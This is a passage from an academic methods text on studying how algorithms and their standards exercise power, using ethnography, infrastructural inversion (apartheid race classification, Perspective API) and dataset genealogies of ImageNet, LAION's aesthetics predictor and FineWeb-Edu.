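Brayne and Christin (2020) later extended the comparison to the police in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, using fieldwork in a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court. Staff in both places feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers, and they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. But the police department applied its software more strictly. Christin attributes this partly to police departments being very hierarchical and courts being fragmented, especially where judges are elected. The tools also differed.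 The police software tracked officers as well as suspects, whereas the courts' tools mainly sorted defendants into risk categories.

Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. This is probably their most useful finding for research on power, because researchers who study only the judge's decision may miss where discretion is exercised.

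Christin uses *triangulation* to mean using algorithms to help with fieldwork, rather than the usual checking of one kind of evidence against another. She and a colleague studied YouTube channels that report on quarrels among the site's celebrities, and found more interviewees by contacting relevant creators whom YouTube, Twitter and Instagram recommended. Creators discussed the researchers in private messages and sometimes sent them these messages by accident, which showed how the community saw them. One creator secretly recorded an interview and asked to publish it, and the researchers later realised that this was part of an attempt to distract from a racism scandal. Recommendations are a quick way to find people, but they leave out creators whom the platform hides, so a study of who gets attention would also need participants from another source.

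### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Ethnographers can now study workplaces where people build tools with language models. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team of three people at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Szymanski joined the team from June to August 2025 and observed it for 70.8 hours. She attended the daily meetings and could read the team's emails and Slack messages.

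The developers wanted the chatbot to learn from conversations between instructors and the university's teaching consultants. They first hoped to record real consultations, but learned that recording could discourage instructors from coming and damage their trust. "I wasn't going to push", the project manager said. The team then staged a few consultations with four participants, but found the transcripts too few and too laborious to clean. Next, it built a simulated instructor that consultants could advise by typing. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 conversations this way, still too few to train the model. The team then generated artificial conversations that imitated the typed ones, bringing the total to 1,000. It did not check the artificial conversations before training because it lacked time.

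Much the same happened with the standards for judging the chatbot. The developers used online guidance to draft criteria for a second language model to use in scoring the chatbot's answers. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts could not immediately see how a change in wording would alter the scores, so they made only minor edits to the criteria. When the team later asked experts to rate whole conversations themselves, this was so tedious that the developers took it over.

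Each step was a sensible response to a shortage of time, consent or data. But together they meant that the chatbot learned mostly from artificial conversations, although it was intended to pass on consultants' expertise, and that experts had less say over what counted as good advice than the plan suggested. An outsider with only the finished model could not have reconstructed these steps, and the developers might not have remembered them so exactly a year later.

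The developers knew about each compromise and could have revisited it, so this was not diffuse power, at least within the team. Instructors who use the chatbot are unlikely to know about any of these compromises. Szymanski and colleagues studied developers and experts, so they cannot say whether the chatbot changed how anyone taught.

### Sites, roles, notes and when to stop

Researchers should choose sites based on the effect they want to explain. To find out why applications from people with career gaps go unread, a researcher needs to study both the vendor that chose the default setting and the recruiter who decided where to stop reading. A researcher with time for only two sites might choose one employer that left the default on and another that switched it off. Hackathons and conferences can substitute for a vendor that refuses access, although people there usually present their work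 at its best.

Within a site, the researcher needs to interview people in different roles, including some who could have stopped the effect and some who are only affected by it. Szymanski and colleagues interviewed all three developers and the project's main sponsor, and chose experts who differed in speciality and how much they had taken part. They held the formal interviews near the end, when they had observed enough to ask about particular decisions.

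Szymanski made brief notes during meetings and expanded them the same day under seven fixed headings. An invented entry for the recruiter's afternoon shows how the headings work.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actors | Recruiter; planning manager, by phone |
| Activities | Reads from the top of the list and stops at the 50th application |
| Artifacts | Ranked list, with no scores or settings visible |
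| Decision points | Closes the vacancy at 4.40 p.m. |
| Rationales | Says that applications "only get worse" further down |
| Tensions and trade-offs | Manager wants interviews by Monday; 850 applications unread |
| Follow-ups | Has she ever read from the bottom? Who can open the settings menu? |

Fixed headings make it easier to compare weeks and, later, to check a numerical measure against what people did. Szymanski also wrote a weekly memo on what she thought was happening and reread the old ones to see whether her interpretation had drifted.

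Ethnographers usually stop at *saturation*, when further visits produce only situations and explanations they have already encountered. Christin adds that they should first look for people and cases likely to differ, since a researcher who keeps talking to the same few engineers will reach saturation quickly. Fieldwork often ends sooner because of budgets or contracts, and researchers should report why they stopped.

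### How fieldwork goes wrong

Fieldworkers can come to believe what the organisation says about itself. Christin cites several ethnographies in which engineers under pressure to expand oversold their software and concealed how much work people still did by hand. A longer stay helps fieldworkers check such claims. Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026), in *AI innovation at the boundaries*, followed a generative AI tool for supporting decisions in a Finnish public organisation for nearly a year and a half. The project continued even though the tool had not delivered what its promoters promised. In a post on the journal's blog, Big Data & Society (2026), they count nine recurring justifications that protected the project. A researcher who stayed only a week would have heard some of these justifications but could not have compared them with later results.

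A detailed account of one site can easily persuade researchers to generalise too far from it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool, and argues that individual judges' distrust of it cannot fully explain this. Such tools may still have power in other courts. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings, citing them to justify punitive measures. A score used this way may matter even when the judge would have made the same decision without it, because it changes what the judge is held accountable for.

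Access can also end without warning, when a sponsor leaves or a company's lawyers get involved. Researchers can limit the damage by analysing their notes as they go and keeping up contacts outside the company. Even with access, researchers sometimes cannot see the work itself. *Configuration Work* (2025) describes this problem with language models in the workplace, which run on closed commercial services and keep changing, and which workers may not want to admit using. Its solution was a studio where workers joined the research, annotated their own conversation histories and compared different models' answers to the same prompt. This reveals hidden use, but only among people willing to show it, and in an unusual setting.

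### The charge of anecdote

Ethnographic studies can be criticized as collections of anecdotes. Christin chose her five newsrooms and four courts rather than sampling them at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for her findings. Szymanski led the analysis of her own notes, and her team did not formally test whether a second reader would classify them the same way.

Seaver replies that the sweeping accounts have less evidence behind them. Critics often write as if web search, predictive policing, film recommendations and high-frequency trading all followed one algorithmic logic, and he sees no more reason to assume this than to assume that all people think alike. Finding out requires looking at particular systems. Ethnographers can also say that they are trying to explain how something happens, and that a few cases chosen to differ may be better for this than a large sample.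 And one court where judges ignore a risk tool's scores is enough to refute the claim that buying the tool determines how judges decide.

Fieldwork does not measure how common something is. A telephone survey would be far better than a year in one personnel office for learning how many of the vendor's customers left the career-gap default on. But the survey's writer would first have to know that the default existed, and would probably have learned it from somebody who had spent time in such an office.

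## Infrastructural inversion: examining standards, categories and defaults

In *infrastructural inversion*, the researcher deliberately studies the forms, categories, file formats and default settings that others use without thinking. The researcher pays as much attention to the people who write and repair them as to those who make the visible decisions. This is a way to look for settings like the career-gap default, which a researcher might not discover even after a year in the logistics company's personnel office, because nobody there has opened the menu that contains it.

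### What counts as infrastructure

The historian Geoffrey Bowker coined the term "infrastructural inversion" in *Science on the Run* (1994), a book about the oil-prospecting company Schlumberger. Star and Ruhleder (1996) took it up in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* while trying to understand why biologists weren't using software that a team had built for them to share research on a tiny worm. Most of the more than 100 biologists they interviewed and observed said they liked the software, but most never signed on, and some turned to simpler internet tools. *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (Star, 2002) admitted that the project had underestimated the problems with local infrastructure.

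Star and Ruhleder argued that whether something is infrastructure depends on who is dealing with it. A water system is background to a cook but a repair job to a plumber. They listed eight properties of infrastructure, and Star added a ninth, the last one below, in 1999.

| Property | Meaning | The career-gap default |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures and technologies | It is part of the ranking, which is part of the hiring routine |
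| Transparency | Users need not set it up again for each task | The recruiter gets a list without touching a setting |
| Reach | It extends beyond one event or place | It affects every vacancy at every employer that left it on |
| Learned as part of membership | Regular users take it for granted, while newcomers have to learn it | New recruiters learn to start at the top |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes people's habits, and their habits shape it | Applicants learn to disguise gaps |
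| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other tools in standard ways | Fixed date fields let the software count months |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what came before | It relies on the old custom of listing jobs by date |
| Visible on breakdown | People notice it when it fails | A sudden change in the ranking prompts questions |
| Fixed in modular increments | Nobody changes it all at once or from above | Each employer has its own copy of the setting |

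Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down because users then have to find out what their task depended on. Someone also has to repair it, which helps show who is able to. If an update accidentally switched off the default for a week, recruiters would see unfamiliar kinds of applicants near the top of their lists, and a recruiter might call the vendor.

Karasti and Blomberg's *Studying Infrastructuring Ethnographically* quotes Star's 1999 remark that "nobody is really in charge of infrastructure". This is not always true, since some infrastructure has an owner who could change it at any time.

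### From four themes to four steps

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) applied the method to classification systems, including those for diseases, nurses' work and race. They set out four themes, and each suggests a step for the researcher.

1. List the categories and standards in force. The first theme is that these are everywhere, even in the glue on an envelope. In the hiring case, the list would include the fields on the application form, the six-month limit, the number of points the software takes off and the order in which it displays people.
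2. Find where each one is written and who maintains it. The second theme is that categories have a material existence in paper, software and buildings. The six-month limit might appear in a configuration file, a manual and a training slide, perhaps with different wording in each.
3. Recover the alternatives that people dropped. The third theme is that the past is indeterminate, because people retell it in the categories that won. Old manuals, drafts and committee minutes help, as do interviews with anyone who argued for something else.
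4. Follow who bears the cost of a poor fit. The fourth theme is the practical politics of deciding what a category includes and leaves out. Appeals, complaints, workarounds and entries marked "other" lead to the people it does not suit.

Star's discussion of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of codes for illnesses and causes of death, illustrates the third step. Star found that the list included falls from cars and commodes but not from elephants. It also included absinthe addiction but not addiction to sniffing petrol, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in Australian cities. Star thought it bad fieldwork to call the list biased and stop there. Its origins in nineteenth-century Paris explain why it included absinthe addiction.

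The steps can also reveal a chain of decisions. A Dutch researcher declined to write for a young journal that Star helped edit, because it was not on his department's approved list. The department approved only journals in a citation index so it could prove its impact to government funders. To get into the index, a journal needed testimony from eminent scholars. Together these decisions discouraged work in new fields, though nobody in the chain had set out to do so.

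### Race classification under apartheid

The National Party came to power in South Africa in 1948 and imposed apartheid, or strict racial segregation. Two laws of 1950 required officials to assign everyone to a racial group, which determined where they could live and work. The main groups were European, Asian, "Bantu" (black African) and "coloured" (mixed race). Parliament passed these laws openly and could have repealed them, so it held power over the system as a whole. But the laws did not settle which group a particular person belonged to. Bowker and Star show that this often depended on clerks, neighbours and head teachers.

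The categories in force were more complicated than the four groups, because different laws could classify the same person differently. A child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, receive an African identity card at sixteen and have to leave home.

The categories were also written in many places. Officials took the first classifications from the boxes ticked in the 1951 census. Some people found the word "mixed" on their old birth certificates, where a clerk had meant only that one parent was, say, Swedish and the other Afrikaans. Black South Africans had to carry a passbook recording their jobs, taxes and much else. In Natal, police arrested an illiterate man, D.L., for allegedly removing pages from his. He could not pay the fine, went to jail, and then could not find work because of his prison record. A friend discovered that the printers had left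 out pages 33 to 48 and put in pages 49 to 64 twice. Nobody had decided to punish D.L. for a printer's mistake, but he had to appeal as far as the Supreme Court to clear his name.

The main alternative was to classify people by descent. At first, the board that heard disputes rejected this, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some black African ancestry. It relied instead on appearance and "general acceptance and repute", so what other people thought of someone became evidence. In Durban, investigators questioned Johannes Botha's neighbours and his four-year-old son because a coloured man, whose car Botha had wanted to buy, had been seen at the door.

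The burden fell mostly on people near the boundaries. By May 1956, officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which somebody disputed a person's claimed group, and had classified only 1,182 of these people as white. A family appealing against a coloured classification waited 14 months on average. Meanwhile, its children could not attend a white school, and enrolling at a coloured one could later count as legal evidence that they were coloured. Some studied by correspondence instead, in one case for eight years. Their parents kept them at home because they had worked out what enrolment would mean, without any official ordering it.

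Head teachers had similar influence. Graham Watson, who studied a white high school in the suburbs of Cape Town, found that the principal usually told the parents of rejected children that the school was full. The principal worried that admitting darker-skinned children would cost the school its white status and make it harder to attract teachers. Because these parents never heard the real reason, they had little basis for an appeal.

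Bowker and Star call the strain on such lives *torque*, the twisting that occurs when a formal classification does not match a person's biography. They use *naturalisation* to mean that people stop noticing that a category was a political choice. Race had no scientific definition that a court could use, and one doctor remarked in 1952 that policemen and tram conductors classified people with more conviction than geneticists could. Some officials reportedly felt people's earlobes, in the belief that black people's were softer.

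### A standard for toxic language

Since 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Social scientists used the scores to measure online abuse, while AI developers used them to filter training data and evaluate finished models. The review contains most of the information the four steps require.

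Jigsaw defined the category of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably drive people out of a discussion. To count toxic texts, researchers also had to choose a cut-off score, such as 0.7, above which a text qualified. This cut-off is easier to miss than the category, and researchers often did not report it.

Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment required it to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let the people labelling training examples mark a comment as toxic for either reason. Jigsaw also retrained the model without issuing version numbers, so researchers could not tell which version had produced a score.

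Perspective became the standard without anyone appointing it. It was free, fast and backed by Google, and it appeared just as regulators were pressing platforms to remove illegal content. Once well-known benchmarks used it, researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. Perspective ignored context, such as who was speaking to whom. Most classifiers of the period did too, so Jigsaw may never have considered the alternative.

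LGBTQ people and speakers of African-American English were among those harmed, because Perspective often gave their inoffensive posts high scores. It also missed abuse in some other languages. For example, an insult that scored 0.97 in English scored 0.10 in Hindi. Developers who filtered training data with Perspective removed a disproportionate amount of these groups' writing. When they also used Perspective to evaluate the resulting model, they could not tell from the scores what was missing.

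*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites this use of Perspective as a case of benchmark scores becoming natural "ground truths". It argues that benchmarking can cause systematic harm through practices that are individually defensible. This describes the researchers who used Perspective better than Jigsaw, which had itself published the finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw had power over the scores because it could retrain the model, but it had much less control over the field's dependence on them, which grew out of hundreds of separate choices.

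Newer standards build on this installed base. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, drew on Perspective's categories and three other schemes. Labellers could also describe hazards that fitted no category, which is an easy way to detect a poor fit, and their notes later became new categories. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, classifies hazardous content in a model's responses, but its categories were not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories. It leaves out elections because that part of the standard is still unstable, so an employer who installs the filter inherits a gap from MLCommons's unfinished work.

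A category missing from every scheme is harder to notice. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety schemes. Of the 144 with clear enough definitions, 104 concerned the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation. None covered a child revealing that another person was hurting them. Egal and Taskin then sent five invented messages to six chatbots, including one in which a child mentions violence at home while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

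The missing category may explain these replies, but Egal and Taskin had no chatbot with one for comparison. Adding such a category would also create problems. They point out that a sensitive filter would flag thousands of ordinary complaints about parents, and that alerting a parent is dangerous if the parent is responsible.

### Where to stop

Star and Ruhleder concede that infrastructure has no absolute boundary. The career-gap default depends on date fields, which depend on the custom of listing jobs by date, and so on back to the calendar. Karasti and Blomberg reply that ethnographers always construct their field of study by choosing what to follow, and should explain those choices. A practical rule is to follow a link only if a feasible alternative at that point might have changed the effect under study. A study would therefore include the form, since employers could have used one without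 dates, but not the calendar.

Without such a rule, the method can be applied to almost anything. Hesmondhalgh (2022), in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*, complains that scholars now use "infrastructure" for the internet, algorithms, websites and social structure in general. He also repeats the anthropologist Brian Larkin's objection that dams and bridges are conspicuous even when they work. Larkin's objection is a fair criticism of Star's list, but it hardly applies to settings hidden in menus.

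### Accident and intention

A category can cause harm that nobody intended, as the absinthe entry and D.L.'s passbook show, so researchers who trace a harm to a category cannot assume intent. But vagueness can also be deliberate. Bowker and Star cite a 1961 argument that South Africa's lawmakers left race ambiguous to shift the burden of proof onto the individual.

The result looks the same either way, so it cannot settle the question. Better evidence comes from documents written at the time, whether anyone warned of the harm, and what the people responsible did once they knew. If the vendor kept the career-gap default after customers complained about lost applicants, the engineer's innocent reason for choosing it would no longer be much of an excuse.

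### Does the choice matter?

Hesmondhalgh's most serious criticism is that studies of infrastructure call things fundamental without exploring whether they have causal consequences. Showing that a category could have been different does not show that a different category would have changed anything else. The defence is that counterfactual history and infrastructure breakdowns can be used to test for such consequences.

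Researchers can use counterfactual history to estimate what would probably have happened if people had adopted an alternative. The method is most convincing when people later adopted that alternative. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, became legally white because his neighbours in Durban swore affidavits that they accepted him as white. Parliament then amended the law to place anyone who acknowledged a particular descent in the corresponding group. The same affidavits would have failed under the new rule, so the choice between classifying people by repute and by descent mattered in cases like Wong's.

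Sudden changes to one person's circumstances can separate the effect of a category from that of prejudice. Officials reclassified the boxer Ronnie van der Walt from white to coloured on the eve of a big match, disrupting his career although his appearance had not changed. Jane-Anne Pepler remained legally white when an operation darkened her skin, but some of her school friends shunned her. Officials also reclassified Sandra Laing after her white school had expelled her at the age of ten. Two years later they made her white again, but white parents still did not want her in class with their children. Official classification and people's own judgements therefore both had effects, and correcting the classification did not undo the effects of those judgements. These cases reached the newspapers because they were extraordinary, so they cannot show how often either effect occurred.

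Perspective's retraining provides a cleaner comparison. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, 49% fewer counted as toxic, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. The prompts were identical, so the change came from Perspective. This shows that the retraining affected published results, but not that it affected which models people later used.

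Jigsaw plans to close Perspective on 31 December 2026, which will be a more complete breakdown. Hartmann's team has saved scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare Perspective with its replacements. If developers switch to other tools and their models then treat African-American English differently, that would be evidence that the old standard had mattered. But platforms have been cutting moderation staff and loosening their rules since 2024, so researchers would have to rule out these and other explanations before attributing the change to the closure.

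## Writing the history of a training dataset

Perspective's scores reflected the comments Jigsaw collected as training examples and the judgements of the people who labelled them. Most AI models are likewise shaped by choices about their training data, often made by people who gathered it years earlier for another purpose. A dataset genealogy, a history of how a dataset was made, applies infrastructural inversion to these choices. Because genealogies rely mainly on documents, researchers can often write them without the cooperation of companies that use the data.

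### ImageNet and its makers

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in some 20,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and other computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford announced it in 2009. It became the standard test of image recognition, and many researchers date the revival of neural networks to the ImageNet contest of 2012.

To find out how ImageNet came about, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, read 15 texts. Ten were by or about Li and the dataset's other creators, including papers, slides, recorded talks and a news article. The other five were by later authors, such as the makers of similar collections of music and 3D shapes. Denton and colleagues wanted texts that were influential in the field, so they chose ones that machine-learning researchers had written. They found three themes.

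The first theme is that more data is better. Li's early work used methods that learn from a few examples, partly because there were few images online. After 2012, researchers wanted ever larger collections, and Google built one with 300 million images for its own use.

The second theme is that each picture has one correct meaning, which anybody can see. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. ImageNet's creators wrote that only about 10% of the images returned by search engines were accurate, which assumes that what each picture shows is a matter of fact. In one talk, Li presented an undergraduate's description of a briefly glimpsed image and joked that the student was "not special".

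The third theme is hidden labor. The team calculated that undergraduates would need 19 years to label the images, so it used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. There, 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the images, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Li called the workers a "godsend", but the team did not publish what it paid them or which countries most of them lived in.

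Denton and colleagues connect the last two themes. If everyone sees the same thing in a picture, it does not matter who labels it, so a team can hire the cheapest workers. This connection is plausible, but the texts cannot show which idea came first. A team that could afford only quick, cheap labels also had a reason to believe that everyone sees the same thing.

Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had already examined ImageNet in *Excavating AI* (2019), which they called an "archaeology" of datasets. They used labels from its categories for people, such as "Bad Person" and "Drug Addict", to expose the assumptions behind the collection. Denton and colleagues build on this work but consider it insufficient. They follow Foucault's use of "genealogy" and ask what made such a dataset possible, including crowdwork websites and the demands of academic publishing and funding. They also look for strategies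 that nobody explicitly intended. The two approaches can lead to different remedies. Someone who has read only the labels might delete the insulting ones, but knowing that they came from WordNet might lead that person to ask whether a list of English nouns was a sensible way to sort photographs of people.

The main gap in these sources is writing by annotators. Denton and colleagues included none, mostly because almost none exists and partly because they preferred influential authors. Their study can therefore show that the creators wrote little about the workers, but not how the workers understood the task or handled images they were unsure about. An earlier research plan, *Bringing the People Back In* by Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), had proposed interviewing people who worked on datasets and doing fieldwork in computer science laboratories, since many working habits leave no archival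 record.

### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

A history is more informative when researchers also test what the dataset or model does. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) does both for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores how attractive an image is. LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to make open datasets. LAION used the predictor to select images from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selected images. Other researchers use the predictor to judge generated images.

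#### The audit

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections. In each, they compared images scoring at least 6.5 with the rest, because computer vision researchers commonly use 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

The first collection was LAION's own selection of about 1.2 billion images, of which roughly 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. Among these high-scoring images, captions mentioning women were more common than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ people were less common. Only 15,706 of them had captions mentioning women, so this finding concerns a small part of the selection.

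The second collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 passed, about one in 1,400. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. No images from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania passed.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art, though they add that it may partly be favouring flat, figurative pictures. A preference for such pictures probably explains a lot of the result, because none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images passed and neither did any medieval ones, although both departments are central to Western art history. Comparing only paintings from several cultures would help to separate the two explanations.

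The third collection, 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, comes closer to such a comparison because it consists mainly of modern Western art. Realistic pictures did best. The predictor passed 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

#### The documents

Taylor and colleagues then reconstructed how Schuhmann had made the predictor, using a blog post, code and data repositories, an academic paper and a ten-minute video. The video was the hardest to find because it was unlisted on YouTube and so did not appear in searches. They came across it in an old message on LAION's public chat server. The video led them to the third of the datasets below, which LAION's blog post had mentioned without a link.

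The predictor learned from 428,632 images in three sets. Two of them, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) and LAION-Logos, date from 2022. Computer vision researchers had collected the third, Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a decade earlier to help people organise photographs.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Where they came from | An English-language photography contest site, 2002 to 2012 | An AI image generator | The web |
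| Who rated them | Users of the site, about 210 ratings per image | 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings | 18 volunteers |
| What a score meant | How good the photograph was for the contest's theme | How good the image was | How good the image was |
| Documentation | Academic paper | Long explanatory file | One sentence |

The record suggests several reasons for the audit's results. About 60% of the images were contest photographs, which may have taught the predictor to prefer realism. AVA's makers had found that photographs on unhappy themes such as fear tended to score lower, and that viewers disagreed most about unconventional pictures. They therefore published the whole spread of votes for each photograph. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the average scores, which don't show how much viewers disagreed.

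Schuhmann also made the main design choices by looking at the results. He kept a simple design because it "worked best just from visual inspection", and relied on his "subjective taste" when he decided to include each dataset once. Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed the predictor to his own taste. This seems right about how he chose between possible predictors, but photographers on a contest site had supplied most of the ratings. The documents don't give his reasons for picking these three datasets, and nobody interviewed him for the study.

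#### A known author without control

One person trained the model behind the 6.5 threshold, explained his reasons on video and asked for volunteers to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor to the model. A researcher who sees the threshold in a paper could easily mistake it for an established standard with no particular origin.

But the author, once found, may no longer be able to change the dataset's effect. Unlike Jigsaw, which ran Perspective as a service, Schuhmann released a file that anyone can download, and he cannot remove its influence from models that others have already trained. He could publish a better version, but ImageNet's history suggests this might not achieve much.

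In 2021, ImageNet's creators released a corrected version with 158 categories of people instead of 2,832. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked which version each of 65 models in a large public library had used. Only one used the corrected version, although 20 of the models came out after it. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offered. Thirty-eight used private versions made by Google and Microsoft, and the other two used a trimmed version made outside the original team. Luccioni and Crawford could not find out how many commercial products used any of these versions.

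ImageNet's creators still control the official copy of the dataset, but not which version people train on. Each organisation that trains a model can choose its version and so has power over its own results, but no one has power over the pattern across all organisations.

### Text from the web

The same method works for text. Language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of public web pages that dates back to 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures in it, including repeat visits. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), the project's main crawl engineer says the claim that it contains the entire web is "absolutely not true". A history of web text therefore has to cover which pages the crawler fetched and which of them a developer kept. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021),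 filtering reduced the Common Crawl text for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 45 terabytes, already compressed, to 570 gigabytes.

A dataset's filters can come from lists used for other purposes. When Google researchers built C4, a widely used text collection, they dropped every page that contained a word from *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, used the list to keep its search suggestions clean and said that its contents were subjective.

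Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. Their classifier labeled 447,032 documents as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in the version without the list and 280,604 in C4. The list had removed 37% of these documents, but less than 8% of all documents. The classifier is unreliable, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Speakers of the language who checked a sample found its features in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

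#### FineWeb-Edu

Developers of newer collections often use a language model to choose what to keep. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, released FineWeb in 2024. It contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. A smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages judged educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how those pages were selected.

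Hugging Face's team had Meta's Llama 3 model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Under the team's instructions, a page earned one point for some basic information on an educational topic, and a third point if it "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The top score required a page perfectly suited to primary or grade school, with no complex content. The team specified this level because it did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages.

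The team then trained a small model to imitate 410,000 of these scores and ran it over all of FineWeb. It checked the model against the other 50,000 scores, which measured agreement with Llama, not with teachers. The team kept pages that scored at least 3, because test models trained on them had the best average results on standard benchmarks. This left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

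So the people who wrote the instructions, the developers of Llama and the creators of the benchmarks all had some influence over what counts as educational. Another filter could have given quite different results. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared this filter with a second popular quality filter on the same Common Crawl snapshot, and found that only 368 websites appeared in both filters' top 1,000.

Other projects have since reused the instructions. *Fanar* (2025) used them to select Arabic pages, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used them to select German ones. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes translating them into Portuguese and giving them to GPT-4o instead of Llama. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered its educational focus sufficient filtering. They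 thus relied on a rule about school lessons to filter out toxic text, although it was not designed for that purpose.

All these developers could read the instructions and change them, and the Portuguese team did replace the classifier after testing it. They hold power over their own datasets. But Hugging Face cannot take back the idea that good text resembles a school lesson now that others have adopted it.

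### When developers withhold their data

These histories were possible because someone had published the data or the code. Many developers publish neither. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for early Stable Diffusion models, but describes the data for a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data". Researchers can still learn something about unpublished datasets from four kinds of evidence.

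Developers' papers often describe a method without releasing the results. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes, for instance, that Meta and Microsoft had used a similar educational filter for Llama 3 and Phi-3. Researchers can learn from this that a filter existed, but not what it removed.

Common Crawl's archive is public, so researchers can examine the material developers started from. Common Crawl cites a finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, by Hagar and Bandy, provides counts by website for 96 snapshots and the web addresses in three filtered collections, which makes it easier to compare pages before and after filtering.

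Websites also publish instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited sites. A quarter of the top thousand blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among news outlets, 55% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 4% of those rated low. The files can also contain hints of private contracts. *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post*, for example, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. But compliance is voluntary, and blocked articles may still reach a developer through users who paste them into chats.

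Such figures could suggest that training data is getting worse, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the educational classifier on FineWeb releases since 2015. The share of text scoring at least 3 rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% of FineWeb in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

As a last resort, researchers can study open models as stand-ins for closed ones. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search engine that lets researchers look up particular passages in the data behind the open model Apertus. Deas and colleagues likewise chose some collections that imitate commercial ones. Researchers can only guess how far their results apply to the commercial originals.

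### A checklist

A researcher starting a dataset genealogy can work through these steps.

1. Identify the exact version of the dataset, and save a copy with its date.
2. Collect papers, code, slides, talks, explanatory files and public chat messages about it. Record how each text was found and why others were left out. Consider whether people expected a message or video to be studied.
3. Find out what the makers wanted the data for, who paid, and which alternatives they tried and dropped.
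4. For each part of the dataset, establish where the items came from, who judged them, how many judges there were and what question they answered.
5. List every threshold, weight and default, with the person who chose it and the reason given at the time.
6. List the people missing from the record, usually annotators and those whose words or pictures were taken, and try to interview some of them.
7. Trace who reuses the dataset and in which version, and ask whether its makers could still correct or withdraw it.
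8. For each suspected cause, write down what would change if it were removed, then test that with an audit.

### Origins and effects

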